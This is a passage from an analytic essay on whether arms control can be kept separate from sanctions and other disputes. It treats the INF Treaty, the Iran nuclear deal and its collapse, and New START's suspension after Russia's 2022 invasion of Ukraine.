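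The treaty's subject also helped. It covered land-based missiles, and quieter submarines did not affect how many of these each side had or how easily inspectors could count them. The sale would have been more awkward for a treaty on submarine-launched missiles, because quieter propellers would have directly affected that treaty's subject by making the missiles that Moscow kept more likely to survive an attack.

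The serious threat to the treaty came from a dispute over another weapons programme. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev accepted most of the zero option, but only if Reagan limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for defences against missiles. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign an INF treaty without a deal on SDI. That October he brought SDI up again and refused to set a date for the Washington summit, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expects Agreement on Missiles* reported. He relented within days.

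Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, by then private citizens, proposed their own condition in an April 1987 newspaper article. They argued that NATO should tie the removal of its missiles to cuts in the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. The two issues were related in substance, because NATO had the missiles partly to offset those forces. Reagan did not adopt the condition, and the United States and the Soviet Union left conventional forces to other negotiations.

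### Gorbachev, the economy and the terms

Gorbachev's priorities are the simplest explanation for the treaty. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko had all refused the zero option, and he accepted it less than three years after taking power. The American Foreign Service Association's *The Odd Couple and the End of an Era* argues that his actions quickly improved the prospects for agreement with the West. But he also faced different circumstances. By 1987 the United States had several hundred missiles in Europe to trade away, whereas in 1981 it had none, and he had to find the money for domestic reform.

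Shultz said in February 1988 that the Kremlin was re-examining its security interests "as a result of necessity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says U.S., Soviets May Be Nearing Better Ties*. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites evidence that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev took power, so the economic pressure was real and predated his leadership.

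Whether the embargo created that pressure is much less clear. CoCom made modern weapons more expensive for Moscow to develop, but the price of oil, the main Soviet export, fell by more than half in 1986, which must have hurt far more. The treaty saved little money, since the missiles it eliminated were already paid for, and it brought no relief from export controls. If the embargo mattered, it probably did so by adding to a general sense that the country could not afford the rivalry, but the evidence doesn't show how much it added.

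The treaty's terms cannot explain its timing, since Reagan had offered much the same terms in 1981, but they help to explain why it survived the embargo and the scandal. Each side secured the removal of missiles it feared, and neither needed a trade concession to make the bargain worthwhile. Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington, which fits poorly with McDonnell's view that rivals cooperate when relative gains seem irrelevant. But Moscow kept thousands of long-range warheads, so the unequal cuts did not threaten the overall balance, and it secured the removal of the Pershing II in return.

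The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988. Soviet troops had begun withdrawing from Afghanistan twelve days earlier, so senators who judged arms treaties by Soviet conduct had less reason to object than in January 1980.

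## Nuclear and non-nuclear sanctions in the Iran deal, 2013–2026

Moscow signed the INF Treaty even though it brought no relief from the Western embargo. Iran, by contrast, would limit its nuclear programme only in return for economic relief, so negotiators could not keep arms control and sanctions apart. Instead, they tried to separate nuclear sanctions from the rest, offering to lift the penalties for Iran's nuclear work while keeping those for terrorism, missiles and human rights abuses. The deal therefore linked nuclear limits to nuclear sanctions and compartmentalized both from all other disputes with Iran.

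### What each side gave

In an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran froze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited sanctions relief. Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union reached the full deal on 14 July 2015. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which suits a power station but is far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process (about 203 kilograms of uranium). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that Iran complied. The main limits on enrichment were to expire after ten to fifteen years.

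In return, the governments promised in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the deal's main text, to lift all UN sanctions and the national sanctions "related to Iran's nuclear programme". How much relief Iran would get depended on which national sanctions counted as nuclear-related.

The United States has two kinds of sanctions on Iran. *Primary sanctions* forbid Americans, and anyone using the American financial system, to do business with Iran. *Secondary sanctions* threaten foreigners with penalties for dealings with Iran that take place entirely outside American jurisdiction (U.S. Treasury and State Departments, *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions*, 2016). The United States cannot prosecute a French bank for a loan it makes in Paris with no American involvement, but it can cut the bank off from American banks.

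The United States lifted mainly secondary sanctions. The exact terms are in the EEAS's *Annex II*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service.

| Lifted for foreigners in January 2016 | Kept |
|---|---|
| Sanctions on oil, gas and petrochemicals | The American embargo on trade with Iran |
| Sanctions on banking, insurance and Iran's currency | The ban on Iranian payments through American banks |
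| Sanctions on shipping, ports, cars, gold and some metals | Sanctions over terrorism, missiles, human rights, Syria and Yemen |
| More than 400 names on sanctions lists | More than 200 names on the Treasury's main blacklist |

Americans gained little new business. They could apply to sell Iran airliners and could import Iranian carpets, pistachios and caviar, and their foreign subsidiaries could trade with Iran.

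The United States said in the annex that it had given "the full and complete list" of its nuclear-related sanctions. A footnote preserved any sanction under a law not on the list, and another sentence said the deal did not change Iran's position on American sanctions. Iran accepted the list as a description of the relief it would get, without agreeing that the remaining sanctions were legitimate.

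President Obama granted most of the relief by waiving laws and revoking executive orders. No president had to ask Congress to repeal anything until 2023 at the latest. Under Jackson–Vanik, presidents had struggled to remove a trade penalty because Congress had written it into law. In the Iran deal, a president could grant relief without Congress, which made it just as easy for a later president to withdraw it.

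### One company, several offences

Nuclear and non-nuclear sanctions were clearly separated on paper, but many Iranian companies fell under both. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force, took part in the missile programme, helped arm militias abroad, and owned companies in construction and other industries. The Treasury had once classified the National Iranian Oil Company as an agent of the Guards. To let foreigners buy Iranian oil, it had to lift the nuclear sanctions and also find that the company was no longer the Guards' agent.

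Suppose that in late 2016 an Italian company wants to sell €20 million of pumps to an Iranian refinery, and a French bank is to lend the buyer the money. The sale is lawful, because the deal lifted the sanctions on equipment for the oil industry. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, shows what the bank still has to check:

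1. **The buyer.** The refinery must not be on the blacklist. Searching the list may not be enough, because the Guards may hold a stake in a company that is not on it. A blacklisted shareholder does not automatically make the sale punishable, but the Treasury advises caution.
2. **The buyer's bank.** Four Iranian banks are still blacklisted. The French bank may deal with Iran's central bank, even though that bank may have blacklisted customers, as long as it stays out of their transactions.
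3. **The currency.** Euros are allowed. Dollars are allowed only if the payment never touches an American bank, which is difficult because large dollar payments usually settle through New York.
4. **The staff and the parts.** The bank's American employees cannot work on the loan. If American-controlled parts make up 10% or more of a pump, it may need an American licence.
5. **The future.** A signed contract gives no protection if the sanctions return. The bank would have 180 days to wind down its business and could still collect what it was owed, but it could not go on lending.

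A 1% fee on the loan would earn the bank €200,000, but it may lose its accounts at American banks if it knowingly handles a significant payment for a blacklisted company.

Washington could have lowered the third barrier by restoring a general licence that, until November 2008, had let foreign banks route Iranian dollar payments briefly through the United States on their way between two foreign accounts. The Treasury chose not to restore it in 2016. Doing so would have reopened the American financial system to Iran, which the administration had assured Congress it would not do.

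### Why the banks stayed away

In May 2015, ten weeks before the deal, an American court ordered the French bank BNP Paribas to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking sanctions. A bank would need the fees from about 40,000 loans like the one in the example to cover that penalty. BNP Paribas had secretly moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, most of the money was for Sudanese clients, and a little over $650 million of the transactions had ties to Iran. New York's regulator also suspended some of the bank's dollar clearing for a year.

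BNP Paribas had deliberately hidden what it was doing, so its case was not a precedent for punishing lawful loans. But the bank had broken primary sanctions, the kind that the Iran deal left in place, and other banks had seen how much a violation could cost them.

On 12 May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met nine senior bankers in London and told them they were free to do legitimate business with Iran. Standard Chartered replied that it would accept no new Iranian clients, and Société Générale and Deutsche Bank also held back. RFE/RL's *Banks Still Wary Of Doing Business With Iran Despite U.S. Urging* reports that the banks wanted written assurances that they would not be punished. Washington was reluctant to give them because doing so might look like softening its sanctions over missiles. A banking source asked what would happen to contracts if Donald Trump won the election in November.

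This was *over-compliance*, in which companies avoid even lawful business for fear of sanctions. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, had previously run the Treasury's sanctions policy. In an article quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he objected that Washington was urging foreign banks to do what it still forbade American banks to do. He also pointed out that nobody claimed Iran had stopped supporting terrorism or testing missiles, according to GBH (2016). The distinction between nuclear and other sanctions determined what Washington would punish, but banks also had to worry about where their clients' money might end up.

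The banks' caution is a clear case of spillover, because sanctions for other offences reduced the relief that Kerry wanted Iran to get. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, complained that the United States had to do "way more" to reassure European banks, according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry*. Iran still sold much more oil, its economy started to grow again, and it ordered new airliners. The relief was smaller than Iran had expected, but large enough for it to keep to the deal.

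### The missile listings of January 2016

The nuclear sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first commitments. The next day the U.S. Treasury blacklisted 11 people and companies for supplying Iran's ballistic missile programme. One was a trading company in the United Arab Emirates that had been buying equipment to make carbon fibre. The acting under secretary, Adam Szubin, said that the United States would vigorously enforce sanctions on Iranian activities "outside of" the deal, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Those Involved in Ballistic Missile Procurement for Iran*.

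Iran condemned the listings but kept to its nuclear limits. It did so again in February 2017, when the new Trump administration blacklisted more missile suppliers, a step the U.S. Treasury called "fully consistent" with the deal. Both governments treated missiles as a separate dispute.

The separation was less complete than Szubin's statement suggests. The administration did not let the missile dispute stop the nuclear deal, but according to The Fiscal Times' *U.S. imposes ballistic missile sanctions on Iran after prisoner release*, it held back the January missile listings for more than two weeks while it negotiated the release of five American prisoners.

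The listings were also small provocations, since eleven suppliers mattered much less to Iran than its oil exports. Iran's reaction could therefore show whether it would tolerate a penalty in principle, but not how it would respond to one that took back most of what it had gained.

### The withdrawal of May 2018

By the spring of 2018, the IAEA had found in ten reports that Iran was keeping its commitments, except on two occasions in 2016 when its stock of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, slightly exceeded the limit. On 8 May, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and ordered officials to restore all the lifted sanctions within 180 days.

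Trump's reasons for leaving the deal were partly nuclear. In the White House's *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, he cited Iran's heavy water and its declared refusal to let inspectors into military sites. The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1* records his argument that the limits themselves were too weak, so that "even if Iran fully complies" it could soon be close to a bomb. An opponent of linkage could have made that argument too, since it concerned only the deal's nuclear terms.

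But the memorandum opened with terrorism, the wars in Syria and Yemen, human rights and the detention of Americans. Trump wrote that some people had expected the deal to moderate Iran's behaviour, but that Iran had become more aggressive in the region. Critics had similarly judged SALT by Soviet conduct in Africa.

A White House fact sheet then set out what Iran had to do besides giving up nuclear weapons. It had to

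- stop developing nuclear-capable missiles and spreading ballistic missiles to others,
- end its support for militant groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas,
- give up its aim of destroying Israel,
- stop threatening shipping,
- stop arming the Houthis in Yemen,
- end cyberattacks on the United States and its allies,
- stop its human rights abuses, and
- stop unjustly detaining foreigners.

Missiles are relevant to the nuclear issue because a country with a warhead needs a way to deliver it. Detained foreigners and cyberattacks have a much weaker connection to it. Iran could no longer earn sanctions relief through its nuclear conduct alone, and the list resembled a demand for a different foreign policy.

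The European governments stayed in the deal and created a payment channel called INSTEX to help their companies trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

### How relabelling made a return harder

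After 2018 the Trump administration also sanctioned existing targets again on different legal grounds. According to a Reuters count published by Israel Hayom (2021), Trump imposed Iran-related sanctions on more than 700 people and organizations, and blacklisted about two dozen institutions vital to Iran's economy under laws against terrorism or weapons proliferation. In September 2019 the Treasury listed Iran's central bank under its counterterrorism order, saying the bank had given billions of dollars to the Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Iran's Central Bank and National Development Fund*).

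American sanctions already covered the central bank, so the new listing added little immediate pressure. It mattered mainly if a later president wanted to rejoin the deal. That president could lift every sanction in Annex II and the central bank would still be blacklisted, because the annex did not include the counterterrorism order. In the pump example, the French bank would now fail the second check, as would almost any foreign bank that financed trade with Iran. The United States could comply with the letter of the 2015 deal while giving Iran very little.

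Some supporters of the policy wanted this result. Mark Dubowitz, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, had urged Trump to build a "wall" of non-nuclear sanctions that a successor could not easily dismantle. An opinion piece opposing the policy in Common Dreams (2021) quotes him as evidence that the real purpose was to prevent a return to the deal. Lawfare says only that the administration "allegedly" chose the labels for this reason.

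The accusations behind the relabelled sanctions may still have been true. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Iran's Central Bank, Again* (2019) notes that Washington cited attacks on Saudi oil fields as the trigger for listing Iran's central bank. Elliott Abrams, Trump's last envoy for Iran, called the listings "legally and morally sufficient". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Tiptoes Through Sanctions Minefield Toward Iran Nuclear Deal*, the Biden administration did not plan to dispute the evidence for the listings. It argued that returning to the deal served American security enough to justify removing them.

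Biden would have had the awkward task of taking Iran's central bank off a terrorism list without claiming either that the listing had been wrong or that the bank had changed. Katzman (2021), in *Analyzing terrorism sanctions on Iran and the path forward*, expected critics to question Biden's commitment to countering Iran if he did. When a sanction is labeled nuclear, Iran knows what it must do to have it removed, but it could dismantle every centrifuge and still not qualify for relief from a terrorism sanction.

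### The failed talks of 2021–22

American and Iranian officials began indirect talks in Vienna in April 2021, with European diplomats carrying messages between them. Iran wanted Washington to remove all the economic sanctions that Trump had imposed or restored. The Americans were prepared to remove those inconsistent with the deal, including some imposed on terrorism grounds, so the two sides had to argue over hundreds of names. The Iran Primer's *Why Lifting U.S. Sanctions is So Complex* notes that the central bank and the national oil company were each sanctioned on both nuclear and terrorism grounds.

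By March 2022 most of a text was ready. After invading Ukraine, Russia held up the talks for some days that month by demanding guarantees for its trade with Iran. A bigger obstacle was Iran's demand that the United States remove the Revolutionary Guards from the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations, to which Trump had added them in April 2019. Biden's officials replied that this lay outside the nuclear deal, so Iran would have to offer something outside the deal in return, such as a promise not to attack Americans in the region. Biden eventually decided to keep the listing.

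Removing the listing would have made little economic difference, since the Guards would have stayed under several other sanctions. But it mattered as a symbol, and neither government could easily give way in front of its own public. American officials said in August that Iran had dropped the demand, but the two sides then failed to agree on an IAEA investigation into old traces of uranium and on Iran's wish for guarantees that the United States would not leave the deal again under its next president. Biden could not guarantee this because he could not bind his successor. The talks broke down that autumn, as the Iranian government began to suppress mass protests and supplied drones to Russia.

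### War and the return of UN sanctions

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new nuclear talks. On 13 June, two days before the next round, Israel attacked Iran, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several weapons if enriched further, and the IAEA could no longer confirm where the material was.

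Britain, France and Germany still had one power under the 2015 deal, the *snapback* of UN sanctions. If a participant reported serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. The three governments started the process on 28 August, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They judged that Iran had not done enough, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

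Unlike Trump in 2018, the Europeans cited breaches of the nuclear limits and set almost entirely nuclear conditions, so they were enforcing the original bargain. Iran replied that the United States had broken that bargain first, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and a memorandum on ending the war followed on 18 June. The memorandum gave Washington and Tehran 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026) reported that Washington waived its oil sanctions for 60 days after the first talks in Switzerland.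 Negotiators planned separate working groups for sanctions, nuclear matters, economic development and implementation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran, US Conclude Technical Talks; Four Working Groups to Be Formed* (2026). The 17 August deadline passed without a deal.

On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal with Iran and moved Vice President JD Vance, who had taken part in the talks, to domestic work. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores its highly enriched uranium, and asked for urgent access. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) infers that inspectors fear Iran may be moving some of the uranium to a nearby enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited. In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that diplomacy was still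 possible if Washington met seven demands or first took steps to build confidence.

In 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It now refuses to send any abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Was the deal too narrow?

Critics of the deal argue that it was too narrow to last. It gave Iran money while leaving it free to build missiles and arm militias, so each rocket attack by an Iranian ally strengthened opposition to the deal in Washington. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the deal in 2015, and Obama never submitted it as a treaty. The deal's narrow scope also hurt Iran, because the remaining sanctions deterred the banks that were supposed to deliver its benefits. On this view, the US was always likely to withdraw, as it did in 2018.

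Defenders reply that the deal did what it was meant to do. Inspectors found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, and Iran tolerated sanctions listings over its missile program and banks' reluctance to do business with it. In repeated-game terms, each side still did better by complying than by cheating. The deal ended because one US president decided to make sanctions relief depend on Iran's conduct in general.

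The sequence of events supports the defenders' account of what ended the deal. If disputes over missiles and banking had been enough to destroy it, Iran should have left first, but it stayed for a year after Washington left. The critics are more convincing about why the deal was so easy to end. It depended on waivers that any US president could withdraw, and its limited scope gave a hostile president plenty of reasons to cite for leaving.

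Their case also holds only if Iran would have accepted a wider deal. Obama's negotiators doubted that it would, since Iran treated its missiles as its main defence and refused to bargain over them. Trump's policy after 2018 was a fairly good test of this. He put far more economic pressure on Iran than Obama had and demanded much more. By the time he left office in January 2021, Iran had agreed to none of the eight additional demands and had at least twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

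## New START under sanctions, 2014–2026

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026. Each country accepted limits because the other did, and neither promised anything about trade. Iran, by contrast, accepted nuclear limits in return for economic relief. New START kept working through the sanctions that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came under much heavier sanctions, the treaty worked for another year before Russia suspended it.

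### Limits and inspections

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) lists its three limits. Each side could have no more than

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers,
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

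Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real totals were somewhat higher.

Satellite images can show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty therefore allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors received a list of the deployed missiles there and the number of warheads on each, then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The two governments also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes about 2,000 times a year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year, dealt with complaints.

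### What survived Crimea

The researcher Hanna Notte argues in *U.S.-Russian Relations Can Still Get Worse* (War on the Rocks, February 2023) that the West was the first to give up compartmentalization. After Russia annexed Crimea, NATO suspended practical cooperation with it and Western governments shut it out of the G8. Washington stopped joint work on missile defence, Afghanistan, civilian nuclear energy, law enforcement and much of space exploration. It wanted both to punish Russia and to put pressure on it, and Obama said that Russia's isolation would deepen if its leaders stayed on course.

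Work on nuclear and chemical weapons mostly continued. The United States and Russia kept negotiating with Iran and, as the Arms Control Association notes, signed a protocol to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Central Asia. They were also still removing Syria's declared chemical weapons under a plan they had agreed on in September 2013. Several American officials built what Notte calls a "firewall" around the Syrian operation, although others in the administration objected.

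The Crimea crisis disrupted only one part of the operation, a plan for NATO and Russia to jointly protect the *Cape Ray*, an American ship involved in the disarmament effort. Notte describes the plan in notes to a separate study of the operation. NATO dropped it after Crimea, which disappointed the Russians, but the work did not suffer because NATO had wanted the Russian ships mainly as a gesture and had never needed them. Cooperation broke down later, over investigations into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Both governments could want the chemicals gone, but Russia was protecting the Syrian government from blame.

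New START continued much as before. Both sides regularly used all 18 inspections a year through 2019, and both met the limits by the deadline of February 2018. Wan, in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, compares their forces when the treaty took effect with those in the last data they exchanged:

| | Limit | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2022 | US, 2011 | US, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
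| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,537 | 1,549 | 1,800 | 1,420 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 521 | 540 | 882 | 659 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 865 | 759 | 1,124 | 800 |

The United States made most of the cuts, because Russia was already below two of the three limits in 2011. This left the two sides closer to equal, which probably made the treaty easier for Moscow to keep.

The 2014 sanctions also interfered little with the treaty. They mainly targeted officials, banks and oil technology, and inspectors could still fly. The United States even began supplying Ukraine with anti-tank missiles in 2018 without losing inspection access to Russian bases.

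### The extension and the talks of 2021–22

The treaty was due to expire in February 2021 unless the two governments agreed to extend it for up to five years. Putin eventually offered an unconditional extension. The Trump administration wanted to bring China into nuclear arms control and wanted Russia to promise talks on every kind of nuclear warhead, and it left office without an agreement. President Joe Biden dropped the demands and agreed to the full five years two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Trump's demands were a form of linkage, but they tied the extension to other arms control issues rather than to Crimea or trade.

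In June 2021 Biden and Putin started a "strategic stability dialogue" to prepare for a successor treaty. That December, with its troops massing near Ukraine, Russia sent Washington draft agreements on security guarantees. When negotiators met in Geneva in January 2022, they found some common ground on missiles in Europe and military exercises, but could not agree on Russia's proposal that NATO stop admitting members. Moscow was therefore linking nuclear talks to NATO's future before the sanctions of 2022.

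Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, becoming the first of the two governments to break off nuclear talks over the war. The Deep Cuts Commission, whose members include Americans, Russians and Germans, calls the suspension a mistake.

The treaty kept operating. The two governments exchanged data in March and September 2022, and Russia gave notice in April before testing Sarmat, a new heavy missile. By 7 April 2022 they had sent 23,609 notifications since 2011, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, and by 1 February 2023 they had sent 25,449. They sent about six a day between those dates, slightly more than the usual rate.

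### Could Russian inspectors reach the United States?

The United States and Russia had paused inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Washington declined to renew the pause in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection in early August. On 8 August Russia closed all its sites to inspectors, using a treaty clause on temporary exemptions. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the American notice a provocation, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

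Russia's explanation was that sanctions had made the treaty one-sided. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) makes these complaints:

- Ordinary flights between Russia and the United States had stopped.
- American allies had closed their airspace to the planes that carried Russian inspectors.
- Countries on the way had tightened visa rules for inspectors and flight crews.
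- American inspectors faced no similar obstacles in travelling to Russia.

The ministry also cited the risk of COVID-19 in the United States. It promised to reopen the sites as soon as the two sides had solved these problems.

The State Department replied that its sanctions were "fully compatible" with the treaty and did not stop inspections (Bugos 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). It later added that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their official planes had workable routes, and that they could also take commercial flights (Bugos 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*).

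The airspace closures were real, and New START could not reverse them because it did not bind the countries between Russia and the United States. Russia said it had raised the matter with those countries and received no answer. The United States gave its details months after the complaint, so Russia may have had a genuine travel problem in August that had been solved by the winter. Outsiders cannot check this because the two governments kept their discussions confidential.

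But officials can usually fix this kind of obstruction. A few overflight permits and transit visas would have dealt with most of it. The consultative commission was due to discuss inspections in Cairo at the end of November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. Ryabkov said the decision came from the "political level", according to AP's *Russia says nuclear talks with U.S. delayed amid differences, tension over Ukraine* (2022). He complained that the Americans wanted to talk only about inspections and would not discuss Russia's questions about how they counted weapons. Russia had little reason to cancel the meeting if it mainly wanted its inspectors to be able to travel.

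A State Department report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the refusal to Russian "grievances" over the measures imposed after the invasion. If that is right, the sanctions contributed to the refusal, but more by provoking retaliation than by grounding planes.

In June 2023, after Russia had suspended the treaty, Washington announced that it would revoke the visas of Russian inspectors and cancel the standing clearances for their aircraft. It had earlier denied that such obstacles existed. It called its countermeasures reversible and offered to resume inspections if Russia did.

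### The suspension

On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the Cairo meeting within 45 days. The department argued that the exemption clause was meant for particular problems at particular sites and could not cover a whole country, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account of the dispute. It also judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit.

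Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. According to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023), Russia would return only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the American effort to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances since 2010. India used a similar argument to suspend the Indus treaty two years later. Neither treaty provided for suspension, though New START allowed a party to withdraw.

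Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to respect the numerical limits. It also kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia therefore kept the treaty's cap on American forces while dropping the provisions that let Washington see Russian ones. Russia lost some information too, since the United States withheld its own data in return.

### Sanctions, the war and the weapons for Ukraine

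| Date | Step | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Washington suspends the dialogue | Invasion of Ukraine |
| August 2022 | Russia blocks inspections | Flight and visa restrictions, COVID-19 |
| November 2022 | Russia postpones the commission | Ukraine, agenda of the meeting |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends the treaty | American support for Ukraine, strikes on Russian bases, British and French weapons |
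| June 2023 | Washington withholds notifications and visas | Russia's suspension |

Sanctions were the main stated reason for only one of these steps. The harshest sanctions came in the first weeks of the war, when Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves, but Russia kept sending data and notifications for the rest of 2022. If Russia had suspended the treaty in retaliation for sanctions, March 2022 would have been the natural time to do it.

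The timing of Russia's decisions on New START fits Western arms supplies to Ukraine better than it fits sanctions. After the Cairo meeting was postponed, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia would not discuss the treaty while Washington was arming Ukraine. In January 2023 Western governments promised Ukraine modern tanks, and Ryabkov again said that conditions were wrong for a meeting. Putin suspended the treaty a few weeks later. His stated condition for resuming it was an end to support for Ukraine, and he did not also require the lifting of sanctions.

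Most of this was tactical linkage, but one Russian complaint was more substantive. Ukraine had tried to strike bases that the treaty opened to American inspectors, and Moscow alleged that Washington was helping with intelligence. An inspector who visits a bomber base learns things that could help someone attack it. The United States rejected Russia's claims, but a government at war might worry about such visits even if it didn't want to use the treaty as leverage.

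The causes cannot be separated completely. The heavy sanctions and the large weapons deliveries both resulted from the invasion, and Russian officials often described them as parts of one hostile policy. The years after 2014 provide some evidence, since the treaty coexisted with sanctions and a smaller war. But those sanctions were much milder, so the comparison does not prove that sanctions on the scale of 2022 would have been harmless on their own.

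Notte thinks Russia copied what the West did in 2014, withdrawing cooperation to change an opponent's behaviour, and that neither attempt worked. Moscow still compartmentalized when it suited its interests. In January 2023 it voted to continue UN aid deliveries into north-western Syria, probably because a veto would have gained it little against the West and would have annoyed Turkey and destabilized a country where Russia had troops.

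### Sullivan's offer

On 2 June 2023 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed separating nuclear risks from the rest of the relationship with Russia. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023), he said that Washington would discuss arms control "without preconditions" and begin work on what should replace New START in 2026, "rather than waiting to resolve all of our bilateral differences". He said Washington would respect the treaty's central limits as long as Russia did, but that the limits it could accept after 2026 would depend on how many weapons China built.

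This reversed two American positions. Washington had suspended the dialogue because of the invasion, and in September 2022 it had said that talks on a new treaty must wait until inspections resumed. Sullivan now asked for neither a withdrawal from Ukraine nor an inspection before talks could begin.

He also overstated Cold War cooperation when he claimed that adversaries "could always find ways to work together" on nuclear risks. Johnson postponed the missile talks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Carter shelved SALT II over Afghanistan, and the Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in 1983. Compartmentalization was common, but either side could abandon it.

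The first Russian replies were mixed. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova found nothing fundamentally new in the speech (*Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a media question*, 2023). Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that the Kremlin's spokesman called the speech "important and positive" and that Ryabkov said Moscow would consider a formal proposal. In January 2024, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov publicly rejected the idea.

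### The Russian case against compartmentalization

The PIR Center's *Against Compartmentalization*, published in the newspaper *Kommersant* on 26 December 2023, is the fullest Russian argument. The paper, from a Moscow institute that studies nuclear weapons, calls for talks on everything at once and compares Russia's offer to "a set lunch, not a choice of dishes". Its argument has four premises.

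Arms control is only a means to a stable military balance and a lower risk of war between nuclear powers, and few of its American supporters would deny this. But it can be useful on its own, and it is most useful when war is more likely. The essay itself relies on that usefulness when it says that New START's limits, even during the suspension, help to reduce the risk of an arms race, and that the centres through which the two militaries exchange warnings still work. Those benefits come from agreements that negotiators had kept separate from other disputes.

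One view is that Russia has less to fear from the number of American warheads than from NATO's expansion and a war on its border that could grow. The point about escalation is reasonable. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States would more likely start from a conventional war than from a surplus of missiles, so a settlement in Ukraine would reduce nuclear risk more than a warhead limit would. But that doesn't mean the limit should wait for the settlement. Russia also started the war that created much of the danger, and it could have reduced that danger without any concession from NATO.

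The essay also calls for any count to include Britain and France. This link is substantive, because their roughly 500 warheads could reach Russia whatever the United States agreed to. Negotiators could discuss those warheads without having to settle the future of NATO.

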